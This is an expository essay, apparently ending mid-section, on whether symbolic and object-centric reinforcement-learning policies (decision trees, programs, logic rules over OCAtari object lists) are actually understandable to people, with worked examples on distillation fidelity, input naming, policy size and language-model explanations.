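# Whether people can understand symbolic and object-centric policies, and how a user study would test it

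## What symbolic and object-centric policies are, and what is claimed for them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings and takes an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that is higher for better results, and the state changes. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a long calculation with thousands or millions of parameters that mean nothing to a reader individually. A *symbolic policy* is instead a decision tree, a program, a set of logical rules or a formula. An *object-centric policy* takes as input objects and their properties, such as the height of a ball, rather than the image pixels that an ordinary policy takes.

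Researchers often combine the symbolic and object-centric approaches and call the resulting policy interpretable. This implies that a person who reads the policy will understand the agent. Several papers that make this claim leave testing it with people for later.

### From pixels to objects

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The world is a square of four cells with a goal at the bottom right, and the agent earns a reward only for acting in the goal cell. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ to the power *t*. Later rewards count for less because γ is a number such as 0.99. One test is enough for a perfect policy. If the agent is in the left column it moves right, and otherwise it moves down.

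That policy is short because somebody had already described the state with two meaningful numbers, the column and the row. A video game doesn't come with such a description. For Atari 2600 games, a standard testing ground, a neural policy usually takes as input the last four frames of the screen, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. A decision tree could run on those numbers, but a reader would learn nothing from a test such as "pixel 3,017 is brighter than 0.4".

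*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents software that turns the screen of more than forty Atari games into a list of objects, each with a category, position, width, height and colour. In Pong, where two paddles bat a ball back and forth, the list contains the ball, the two paddles and the two scores. The software can find the objects by their colours on the screen or read them from the console's memory, which is about fifty times faster. Neither method is available outside a simulated game. Neural networks that had to discover the objects were less accurate. On seven games, two such systems averaged 31 and 77, compared with 94 for the memory method, on a scale where 100 means no missed or false detections.

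Someone also has to decide what counts as an object. OCAtari treats walls and mazes as background, so a policy written only over its list of objects cannot mention them. Delfosse and colleagues think this does no harm in Pong, where an agent can learn the boundaries, but they expect problems in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze matters.

A policy can take objects as input without being symbolic. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on eight games by feeding the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames into an ordinary neural network with two layers of 64 units. These agents played at least as well as agents trained on pixels. The inputs of such a policy have names, but its calculation is as opaque as that of a policy trained on pixels.

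### The written forms

Here is a small invented policy for Pong, used as an example throughout. "Ball" and "paddle" are the heights of the ball and the agent's paddle, in pixels above the bottom of the screen.

```
if ball − paddle > 4:          move up
else if ball − paddle < −4:    move down
else:                          stay
```

Suppose the ball is at 62 and the paddle at 48. The difference is 14, which is more than 4, so the paddle moves up. If the ball is at 47 instead, the difference is −1, so both tests fail and the paddle stays where it is. *Tracing* means working out one action step by step while looking at the written policy.

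These three lines are a decision tree with two tests and three endings, called leaves. It is an *oblique* tree because each test combines two features. Most tree-learning algorithms produce *axis-parallel* trees, in which every test compares a single feature with a constant, such as "ball > 50" or "paddle > 40". An axis-parallel tree cannot directly test whether the ball is above the paddle, so it has to approximate that comparison with many single-feature tests. If it divides the ball's height into ten bands and then checks whether the paddle is below, inside or above the band, it needs 27 tests and 28 leaves to do roughly what the oblique tree does with two tests. Each test is easier to read, but it is much harder to see that the policy is to follow the ball.

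A program can do more than a tree because it can do arithmetic and use past observations. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. Their printed program for the accelerator uses two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track, the target for the engine-speed reading is 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. The accelerator setting is then 3.97 times the gap between target and reading, plus 0.01 times the sum of the recent gaps, plus 48.79 times the drop in the reading since the previous step. Control engineers will recognise this as a standard controller. Other readers can follow the arithmetic but may have little idea what the car will do.

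The second half of that program is a formula, and a formula can also be the whole policy. If the Pong paddle could move at any speed, "speed = 0.5 × (ball − paddle)" would also make it follow the ball, with a speed of 7 in the case traced above.

Logical rules work with relations between objects. NUDGE, a method that Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced, writes its policies in first-order logic, which has variables that can stand for any object. In that notation the upward half of the Pong policy would be

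```
up(agent) :- type(X, agent), type(Y, ball), above(Y, X)
```

which means: go up if there is a ball and it is above the agent. One of the paper's own rules sends the agent to the right when the key lies on that side and the agent does not yet have it. The rules are not the complete policy, though. A condition such as "close by" holds to a degree between 0 and 1, each rule carries learned weights, and the agent's choice comes from adding all of this up. When two rules point to different actions, the words alone do not settle which one wins. The sets can also grow. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, count 16 rules with 46 conditions in the NUDGE policy for Seaquest, a game about a submarine.

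### How researchers make them

The most common method is to train a simpler policy to imitate a neural network that already plays well. This is called *distillation*, and the simpler policy is called a *surrogate* for the network. The surrogate's *fidelity* is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network.

A decision tree fitted to a recording of a network's play tends to fail, because the tree's small mistakes lead to states that the network never visited, and the recording has no examples for those states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses this with DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner plays and the teacher labels the states that the learner reaches. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapts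 DAgger to decision trees in a method called VIPER.

1. Let the network play some games, and record every state with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training set from the record, taking a state more often the more a wrong action would cost there.
3. Fit a decision tree to that set with a standard algorithm.
4. Let the tree play. Add the states it reaches to the record, each with the action the network would have chosen.
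5. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best of the trees.

VIPER extends DAgger with the weighting in step 2. The weight of a state *s* is V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*). V(*s*) is the total reward the network can expect from that state if it acts as it normally would, and the second term is the total it can expect after the worst available action. With made-up numbers for Pong, the totals might be 10 and 2 when the ball is about to reach the paddle, which gives a weight of 8. When the ball is flying away, they might be 10 and 9.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. The tree is then trained on the first state eighty times as often as the second, so more of its tests go towards choosing the right action in states where a bad one would lose a lot of reward.

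Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show that a surrogate with high fidelity to its teacher can still play badly. The teacher walks left and turns down at one cell to collect a large reward. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that cell but gets no reward, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a nearly as large reward at the far end.

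In Pong, VIPER's smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), compared with 7,967 for DAgger's. VIPER needed only 31 nodes for a toy version of Pong and 3 for balancing a pole on a cart, but it needed 9,757 for a simulated running robot. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees so that software could verify the policies, not so that people could read them, and they distinguished their work from earlier studies that aimed at interpretability.

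Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that VIPER's trees still do not strike the best balance between size and performance. The alternative is to train the symbolic policy directly on the reward instead of imitating a network. The tree is then the agent itself, which also removes the worry that it misdescribes a network. But direct training is hard. Kohler and colleagues tried it on their four-cell world by letting the agent choose, at each step, between moving and performing a test such as "is the column the left one?" The agent knew only the answers it had received so far, so a sequence of tests followed by a move formed a path through a tree. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found the best one-test tree in 3% of runs, whereas it found the best policy half the time when the agent could see its full state. Kohler and colleagues advise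 other researchers to keep imitating networks or to fix the shape of the tree in advance.

Direct search does better when the building blocks are larger. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for programs that set the order in which a factory's machines process jobs. Their method, ProRL, randomly alters a program's if-else structure, tunes its numbers, and keeps whichever version finishes the work soonest. Each branch ends in a familiar rule of thumb, such as "shortest task next". NUDGE falls between the two routes because a neural network guides the search for rules and the reward then sets their weights. In NEXUS, a recent system by Emunds and colleagues, a language model drafts the rules from the game's manual, and a person checks and adjusts them.

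### What "interpretable" means

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers were calling models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and separated several meanings. The most relevant here is *simulatability*. A model is simulatable in the strict sense if a person can take in the whole model at once, which means they could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton noted that simulatability has two senses for trees, one based on the size of the whole tree and the other on the length of the path from root to leaf, because the size can grow much faster than the path. VIPER's Pong tree has 769 nodes, 384 of which are tests, but if it were perfectly balanced, no action would take more than nine tests. A person could therefore trace one move in a minute without understanding how the tree plays overall.

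For this reason Lipton denied that trees, rule lists or linear models are inherently interpretable, and argued that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the point to VIPER, arguing that the rules behind a deep tree's action can always be computed, but that people cannot do the computation themselves. Lipton also defined *decomposability*, which requires every input and every part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. The inputs to VIPER's Pong tree include the paddle's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), which probably few players find intuitive.

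Lipton treats simulatability as a property of the model, but more recent work often measures it in a reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which someone who has received an explanation can correctly predict the model's outputs. This definition is more useful for an experiment because researchers can score a person by the share of states for which they name the right action.

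*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and distinguishes three levels of evidence for it.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. Factory planners would use ProRL's programs, and the researchers would check whether the planners caught more bad schedules.
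- *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Volunteers might see the Pong tree and a position of the ball and say what the paddle will do, or say what would have to change for it to do something else.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher counts nodes or rules, and lets the count stand for interpretability.

Doshi-Velez and Kim see some value in this kind of counting because it takes little effort and suits methods that are still immature. However, they consider it most appropriate for a class of models that experiments with people have already validated. Researchers at the time mostly judged interpretability either by such a count or by whether a system proved useful in an application. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that both approaches rely largely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

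### Readability offered as understanding

A written policy has *structural readability* if its parts have names and a person can follow its steps on paper. *Human understanding* is a property of the reader, and consists of what that person can correctly predict, detect, repair or do after seeing the policy. The Pong tree is about as readable as a policy can be, but it uses only the ball's position and ignores where the ball is going, so a fast, steep shot will beat it. None of its three lines states this weakness. Readers have to work it out by combining the rule with some knowledge of how balls move, and only some of them will.

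Most of the claims researchers make for symbolic policies are about understanding. Delfosse and colleagues present NUDGE's rules as ones that humans can read out. The OCAtari paper argues that object-centric agents are needed to tell whether bad play comes from a missed object or from faulty reasoning, and to expose misaligned policies, which neural networks can learn even in Pong. Verma and colleagues claim that programs are easier to interpret than neural networks, and they describe the policies they found as human-readable. They also say that their choice of programming language characterises what they "consider 'interpretable'", so they are stipulating what counts as interpretable.

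Hu and colleagues call ProRL's programs human-understandable and say that users can verify and edit them. Their example program computes two weighted sums, A and B, each of five quantities. If A is positive, the factory next serves the job with the most work left. If A is not positive but B is, it serves the job with the fewest operations left. If neither is positive, it picks the shortest operation. The weights below are from their program, and the values are invented.

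| Quantity | Value | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.00 | −1.11 |
| Spread of load across machines | 0.5 | 0.79 | −0.24 |
| Share of machines free | 0.5 | −0.84 | 1.66 |
| Share of operations available | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Spread of remaining time across jobs | 0.5 | −0.84 | −1.98 |
| Spread of remaining operation times | 0.6 | −1.84 | 1.46 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **−0.069** | **0.026** |

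Test A fails, B passes, and the job with the fewest operations left goes next. If the last value drops from 0.6 to 0.5, test A comes to 0.115 and the job with the most work left goes next, which is close to the opposite priority. Anyone with a calculator can trace both cases, but it is much less clear that a planner who had read the program would have predicted the switch. Hu and colleagues concede that large programs are hard for people to understand, and they limit the depth to four. Their evidence that the programs are interpretable consists of a worked reading of one condition, a plot in which the program's decisions form clusters, and an explanation from ChatGPT. They leave studies with human subjects to future work.

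Emunds and colleagues are more careful, but they also leave a user study for later. The top level of their Seaquest agent is a program of a few lines that makes it surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, otherwise fight an enemy if one is nearby, and otherwise rescue a diver if one is available. Neural networks carry out each of these skills, and the paper explicitly limits its claims to why the agent selects a skill and what the skill is for, not how the agent executes it. To show that the program is simulatable, they count its rules and the checks it makes per decision, and note that the totals fit within human working memory.

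The same step appears outside reinforcement learning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models for ordinary prediction tasks, defines simulatability by what a human can reasonably inspect and calculate, and says it ensures this for decision trees by limiting their depth. A depth limit bounds the work of tracing one prediction, but it cannot ensure that people trace it correctly or learn anything about the model from doing so.

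Part of the explanation is practical, since experiments with people take time and money and need ethical approval, but part seems to be a preference. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) announced the first workshop on interpretable reinforcement learning in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They named the lack of definitions as the field's biggest challenge, and one of their questions for the workshop was how to define and measure a policy's interpretability rigorously "without user studies".

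## Where understanding can be lost between the policy and the reader

A policy reaches its reader in stages. Someone chooses and names the inputs, and the reader is often shown a simpler policy in place of the one that controls the agent. The reader then has to understand the whole text and work out from single actions what the agent will do over time, sometimes with the help of a prose summary that a language model wrote. A mistake at one stage carries over into the next, and the reader may not be able to detect it from the text.

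### Naming the inputs

This stage turns the screen, or the game console's memory, into the named quantities that the policy uses, and it can leave things out. OCAtari lists only small things that the agent can interact with, so it omits the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), whose agents depend on these lists, says that future versions must cover mazes and platforms. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent playing Seaquest cannot learn to act on its oxygen level if the list does not include it. Someone who reads such a policy and finds no rule about oxygen might conclude that the agent has learned to ignore it, when the agent never had the information.

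The list can also include objects the reader cannot see. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, so some frames do not show them, but Delfosse and colleagues chose to let OCAtari keep tracking hidden objects through the console's memory. A person tracing the policy from a screenshot of such a frame would lack an input that the policy has.

Names like "enemy 2" cause a further problem because they may refer to a position in the object list rather than a particular enemy. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) reports that agents using a simple neural network over fixed list positions lost 85–93% of their performance when the list was shuffled and the scene left unchanged. A decision tree that tests "enemy 2" depends on the order in the same way, and a reader looking at three identical submarines cannot tell which one it tests.

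All of this assumes that the software locates the objects correctly. Most studies ensure this by reading the positions from the console's memory. Derstroff and colleagues do so too, but say that the field still needs to study the effect of detection errors. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a system called INSIGHT to find the objects from pixels. For the objects that its policy used, the average error was 1.3% of the screen's width or height in Pong, but 14.8% in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. "The car's position" in a Freeway policy therefore refers to an estimate that is off by about a seventh of the screen on average.

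Some policies have inputs with no meaning at all. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, turn Atari agents into decision trees without using a list of objects. A neural network compresses the last four frames into 16 numbers, F1 to F16, and the tree tests those. For one state in Ms. Pac-Man, the path through the tree is:

1. F13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so go to the right branch.
2. F7 is 0.00, which is at most 1.97, so go to the left branch.
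3. F11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08, so take action 7.

Anyone can follow these steps, but they contain nothing about ghosts, pellets or walls. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this loss of meaning and hope to use vision-language models to name the features. They also applied their method to LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. Its inputs are physical quantities, and one path in the tree fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast enough and not rotating much to one side. A reader can compare this rule with common sense. Their study with 50 people, however, used a Ms. Pac-Man tree.

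A familiar name can also mislead the reader. In a logical policy, a function computes to what degree a relation such as "left of" holds between two objects. People usually write these functions by hand, but in *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) the agent learns them. Each relation is a small neural network that receives the horizontal and vertical distance between the two objects, and training adjusts it so that the rules earn more reward. The most useful meaning of a relation depends on the game. In Kangaroo, the player should count as left of a ladder only when both are on the same platform. In Seaquest, height need not matter for "left of a diver". In Skiing, the learned relation covers positions to the left of a flag and slightly uphill of it, because the skier has to steer before reaching the gate.

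Shindo and colleagues warn that nothing in this kind of training prevents "left" and "right" from being swapped. In the Kangaroo rule "go right if the player is left of a ladder", the meaning of "left of" could drift, because the reward pushes the relation towards being true wherever going right leads to more reward, whether or not that has anything to do with the ladder. To counter this, a language model writes a generic version of each relation, and the training penalises the agent for departing from it. The table gives the average scores in a simplified Kangaroo without enemies. Where two scores appear, they are for two different language models.

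| How the relations came about | Score |
|---|---|
| Generic versions, left unchanged | 910 and 1,112 |
| Learned from reward without the penalty | 1,280 |
| Learned from reward with the penalty | 3,540 and 3,625 |
| Written by hand for this game | 3,683 |

The agents improved as their relations moved away from the generic versions, so playing well required some departure from the ordinary meaning of the words. Other departures were mistakes. Some agents treated the player as left of a ladder when the player was next to a different ladder on another platform. "On ladder" was biased towards the top platform regardless of which ladder was meant, probably because reaching the top gives a large reward. Shindo and colleagues found these errors mostly where the penalty was weak. They saw the errors by mapping where on the screen each relation was true, and a reader who has only the rules would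 need the same maps to see them.

### From the acting policy to the displayed one

The policy that acts is often not the one that the reader sees. The usual check on the difference is the surrogate's fidelity, or as a formula:

```
F = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1[surrogate(s) = original(s)]
```

Here *S* is a set of test states and |*S*| is the number of states in it. The bracket equals 1 if the actions agree in state *s* and 0 if they differ, and Σ adds these values over all the states. If the two policies agree in 780 of 1,000 states, the fidelity is 0.78.

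Qian and colleagues ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes (complete games) and recorded every state with the action the agent took. As surrogates, they fitted three kinds of simple model to these records, including a decision tree and a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. For one LunarLander agent, a DQN (a standard type of neural network for choosing actions), the decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states but achieved only 45.6% of its return, the total reward of an episode. The logistic regression matched the agent less often, in 73.0% of states, but achieved 198.4% of its return.

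Part of the reason is that fidelity, as in the corridor example, ignores how much harm each mistake does, and a lander's mistakes do the most harm just above the ground. Another part is that Qian and colleagues fitted the models to states that the original agent visited, which they say keeps a surrogate faithful to the agent's real behaviour. They did not add the states that the tree reaches through its own mistakes, as VIPER does. The 198.4% figure needs some caution, because Qian and colleagues count this agent among their weaker ones and percentages of a low return can vary widely. Even so, a person who studied the logistic regression would be learning about a policy that flies much better than the original agent.

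Perfect fidelity can also mean very little. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree is a single leaf that always agrees with the agent. Qian and colleagues rightly treat this agreement as uninformative.

They conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This makes sense if the surrogate will replace the network. But if the network still chooses the actions and people read the tree to predict them, fidelity matters more. The LunarLander tree has 78.0% fidelity, so a reader who traces it without error will still be wrong about the network's action in 22% of states.

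The reader may not see the surrogate that the researchers scored. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut off at three levels to keep them legible, but the published fidelity and return are those of the full trees. The printed trees do allow a partial check, because each leaf is printed with the number of recorded states that reach it and the share of them in which the network took the leaf's action. The average of those shares, weighted by the number of states, is the printed tree's fidelity on the recorded states. In the Ms. Pac-Man example above, the path ends in a leaf with 76,141 states and a share of 99.7%, so the printed tree almost always matches the network there. A leaf with a share of 60% would differ from the network in two states out of five.

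In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) use the term "information loss" for the gap between the trained policy and the displayed one. They measured it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a *d* above 0.8 is a large difference. They found a *d* of 3.449 between neural networks and the depth-5 trees distilled from them, and 2.527 for depth-8 trees.

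Their alternative, SYMPOL, trains the tree itself. The standard way to train a network is to change its numbers slightly in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work directly on a tree, because a slight change to a threshold usually leaves every action the same. SYMPOL chooses actions with an ordinary tree, in which every test has a yes-or-no answer, but calculates the improvements as if the answers could vary smoothly between yes and no. The policy is therefore an ordinary tree throughout training and needs no conversion at the end. Its *d* was −0.019, which is practically no loss.

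In LunarLander, SYMPOL scored −57 on average, well below the neural network's 241 but above the distilled trees' −197 and −150. SYMPOL therefore gives the reader an exact description of an agent that lands badly. Distillation lost little in DoorKey, a grid puzzle, where the distilled trees scored 0.958 and 0.961, compared with 0.963 for the network. Marton and colleagues argue that when information is lost, people cannot be sure that they are interpreting the actual policy. That is right, but their measure compares scores rather than actions, so it would not detect a surrogate that reached the same score in a different way.

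In some systems the displayed rules control only part of the action. GRAIL combines its logical rules with a neural network by the formula

```
π = β × π(network) + (1 − β) × π(rules)
```

where each π is a set of probabilities for the possible actions and β is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. Suppose that β is 0.6, that the rules give "up" a probability of 0.9 and "down" 0.1, and that the network gives the reverse. The probability of "up" is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, and the agent is more likely to go down, against its own rules. Shindo and colleagues also print the rules that set the weight. In Kangaroo, for example, control shifts to the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is near. A reader can learn from this when the network takes over but not what it will do, and these are the moments when the player is in danger.

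### The size of the whole policy

Even an exact and well-named policy must be small enough for a reader to keep in mind. In a full tree of depth *d*, choosing one action takes *d* tests, but the whole tree contains 2^*d* − 1 tests and 2^*d* leaves.

| Depth | Tests for one action | Tests in the tree | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 63 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 255 | 256 |

A reader who traces one action through a tree of depth 6 sees fewer than a tenth of its tests, but many of people's questions are about the whole policy. To find out when a lander fires its main engine, the reader has to collect every leaf with that action. If four actions share the 64 leaves equally, the reader has to combine 96 conditions, six for each of 16 leaves. Questions about small changes are hard for a similar reason. If the craft were falling slightly faster, the result of the root test could flip,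 and the action would come from the half of the tree that the reader has not looked at.

Real trees are usually smaller than their depth allows. Marton and colleagues trained SYMPOL's trees at depth 7, which allows a total of 255 tests and leaves, and pruning left about 50 on average. Their pruning removes only branches that no state can reach, such as the "yes" branch of "speed above 5" in a part of the tree where the speed is already below 3, so the smaller tree is still the same policy. Cutting a tree off at three levels changes what it does.

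How hard a policy is to understand depends on whether its parts follow a pattern, as well as on how many parts it has. One of SYMPOL's trees, with six tests and seven leaves, drives a car that has to get up a hill. Marton and colleagues summarize the tree in one main rule, which is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. The car's position mostly affects how hard it accelerates. A tree of the same size without such a pattern would have no short summary, so the reader would have to remember all seven leaves.

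### From one action to behaviour over time

The rule for the car does not include the reason it works, which is that the car gains speed until it can get over the top. To see this, a reader needs to know how the car and the hill behave as well as how the policy does. At this stage the reader uses the policy, a starting state and a mental model of the environment to predict what will happen.

The steep shot that beats the invented Pong policy shows how a reader can predict every action correctly and still fail to predict the result. Suppose the ball is at 62 and rises 6 pixels per step, while the paddle is at 48 and can move 4. The gap of 14 pixels grows by 2 at each step, so a reader who predicts "up" ten times is right every time. After ten steps the gap is 34 pixels, and if the ball arrives then, the paddle misses it.

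Chance adds to the difficulty. In Derstroff and colleagues' Atari set-up, which follows common practice, the policy chooses an action every four frames, and the console repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. So even someone who understood the policy and the game perfectly could not say for certain where the paddle will be a few steps later.

Small errors also add up. If a reader predicts each action correctly with probability 0.9, and the predictions are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.9 to the power 10, or 35%. Ten decisions in an Atari game take about two thirds of a second. The same calculation with the LunarLander tree's 78.0% fidelity gives 8%.

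The chance of a perfect run is the product of ten factors, each the chance of getting one step right given that all the earlier ones were right. The 35% figure sets every factor to 0.9, which assumes that the steps are independent. This assumption fails in several ways. When an agent keeps doing the same thing, as a paddle does while the ball is far away, a reader who gets the first step right will probably get the rest right too, so the later factors are close to 1 and the chance of a perfect run can be as high as 90%. It can also be much lower than 35%. A reader who does not see the new state after each step has to imagine it, and the imagined ball can drift away from the real one for several steps before this leads to a wrong prediction. Errors may also be concentrated at difficult decisions. If each run of ten steps contains one such decision and the reader always gets it wrong, the reader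 is right on 90% of steps but never predicts a whole run correctly. An accuracy of 0.9 on single actions is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 90% on runs of ten, so a study of how well readers predict runs has to test runs directly.

People may not need to predict the exact sequence of actions to understand a policy. A paddle that follows a slow ball will end up level with it whether it moves up now or one step later, so a reader can predict that outcome even if they get some of the steps wrong.

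Marton and colleagues worked out an agent's behaviour by reading its tree. The agent had learned to cross a small grid with patches of lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. They saw from the tree that the agent only followed the wall, by keeping an empty space to its left, and avoided stepping into lava. The tree contained nothing about finding the goal. They predicted that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. This is evidence that people can work out behaviour from a written policy. But the tree was small, the world was a simple grid, and the readers were the researchers who had built the method.

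### Translation into prose

Many people cannot read logic or algebra, so some researchers add a final step in which a language model explains the policy in plain English. The policies of Luo and colleagues are equations that compute a score for each action from the positions of objects. When they gave GPT-4 only the equations, it wrote empty statements, such as that the policy was complex and non-linear. They therefore added a description of the game and its actions and gave the variables meaningful names. They also told the model to work from the inputs to the intermediate quantities, then to the scores, and then write a summary. When they wanted an explanation of a single decision, they also gave it the positions of the objects, the action taken, and how strongly each position affected the probability of that action.

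GPT-4's text for Pong was easy to read but partly wrong. It described the agent as less likely to move up when its paddle was already moving up. Luo and colleagues could confirm this for one part of the equations but found it hard to work out for another. A second explanation got the motion of the agent's paddle wrong, possibly because the estimated coordinates fluctuated. If so, an error in the inputs led to an error in the text. The text also included the useful finding that the agent's decision depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, which suggests that the agent was exploiting the opponent's fixed way of playing. Luo and colleagues present these explanations as examples and leave measuring their quality to later work.

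*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* objects that such explanations more likely come from what the language model already knows about the game than from an understanding of the equations. The empty answers to the bare equations are consistent with this. The discovery about the opponent's paddle is some evidence against it, since general knowledge of Pong would suggest that a paddle follows the ball. But the prompt already listed how strongly each input affects the output, so GPT-4 could have found the answer there without understanding the equations. Newer models should make fewer algebra mistakes than GPT-4 did, but they also know the games at least as well, so using them would not settle whether the explanations come from the equations or from prior knowledge.

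The explanations in ReShap have the opposite weakness. Qian and colleagues asked a language model to trace the Ms. Pac-Man tree and translate the result into a reason that makes sense in the game. The model answered that the agent took action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and F7 and F11 were below theirs. This is accurate but only repeats what was already in the tree.

Researchers could test for recitation by changing the policy and keeping the description of the game the same. In the Pong policy, they could replace the ball's height with the height of the opponent's paddle and ask the model for a new explanation. If the explanation is based on the policy, it should change. They could also leave the policy out of the prompt to see how much of the explanation the model produces from memory. A stricter test would disguise the game by describing it as an unfamiliar task and renaming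 its objects.

The study could then score each explanation by how well a new reader, who has seen neither the policy nor the game's usual strategy, can use it to predict the agent's actions. The test should use states in which "follows the ball" and "follows the opponent" lead to different predictions. In most states they lead to the same one, because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9% correlated in normal play, according to the paper that raised the objection. With the ball at 62, the agent's paddle at 48 and the opponent's at 30, the original policy moves the agent's paddle up and the altered one moves it down. If readers of the new explanation still predict "up", the language model has described Pong rather than the policy.

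## Measures of interpretability that use no people

Few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm that 128 of them (0.7%) had tested a method on people. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for such tests only in papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase like "human experiment" or "user evaluation", and their list of phrases leaves out "user study". They point out that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. They also cite a survey of explainable reinforcement learning in which 17 of 25 papers had no user testing.

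Many papers report a *proxy measure* in place of tests on people. This is a number calculated from the policy alone, such as its size.

### Why researchers avoid user studies

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) names two obstacles to user studies besides cost and ethical approval. Studies need a variety of participants, and researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability, so a result holds only for one group of readers, one application and one definition. According to *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023), recruitment is even harder when the policies are programs, because participants have to understand both the game and programming. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds that testers with different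 skills may reach different conclusions, and that people may favour a persuasive explanation over an accurate one.

The worry that an explanation can be persuasive but wrong applies mainly to studies that ask people how much they like it. If participants have to predict the agent's next action, such an explanation lowers their score. Because people differ in skill, it makes sense to test several kinds of reader, as a policy may be interpretable only to programmers.

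Xiong and colleagues instead hide the inputs that an explanation ranks as important and check whether the agent's action changes. This test can show that the explanation describes the agent accurately, but not that a reader learns anything from it.

### Running time and file size

The simplest proxy for a tree's interpretability is its number of nodes, which Marton and colleagues, among others, report. Kohler and colleagues object that a reader working out one action visits only a few nodes. Nor can node counts be used to compare a tree with a neural network, which has weights instead. Earlier researchers timed different policies as they ran, but Kohler and colleagues consider those comparisons unfair when one policy uses optimised array calculations and another runs step by step.

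Their own method distills neural networks that already perform well into linear formulas, axis-parallel and oblique decision trees of up to 128 nodes, and small neural networks. They repeated this with several versions of the imitation procedure, which produced about 40,000 policies. About 35,000 were for eight simple control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots, and only 400 for four Atari games, where the policies took OCAtari's object lists as input.

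They then "unfolded" the policies, which means that they rewrote each one as a plain Python program that performs its operations one after another, without loops or calls to a mathematical library. One of their examples is a linear policy for the car that has to get up a hill. With names in place of the original's `s[0]` and `s[1]`, it computes three scores:

```
left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
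coast = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
```

The car takes the action with the highest score. When the car is at position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, and moving right at 0.03, the scores are −0.834, 0.150 and 0.683, so it pushes right. Choosing the action takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons.

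Kohler and colleagues took two measurements of each unfolded program, one for each of Lipton's two senses of simulatability. They used the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the work of tracing one action, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. Unfolding was necessary because without it, policies of the same kind got almost the same scores however many parameters they had.

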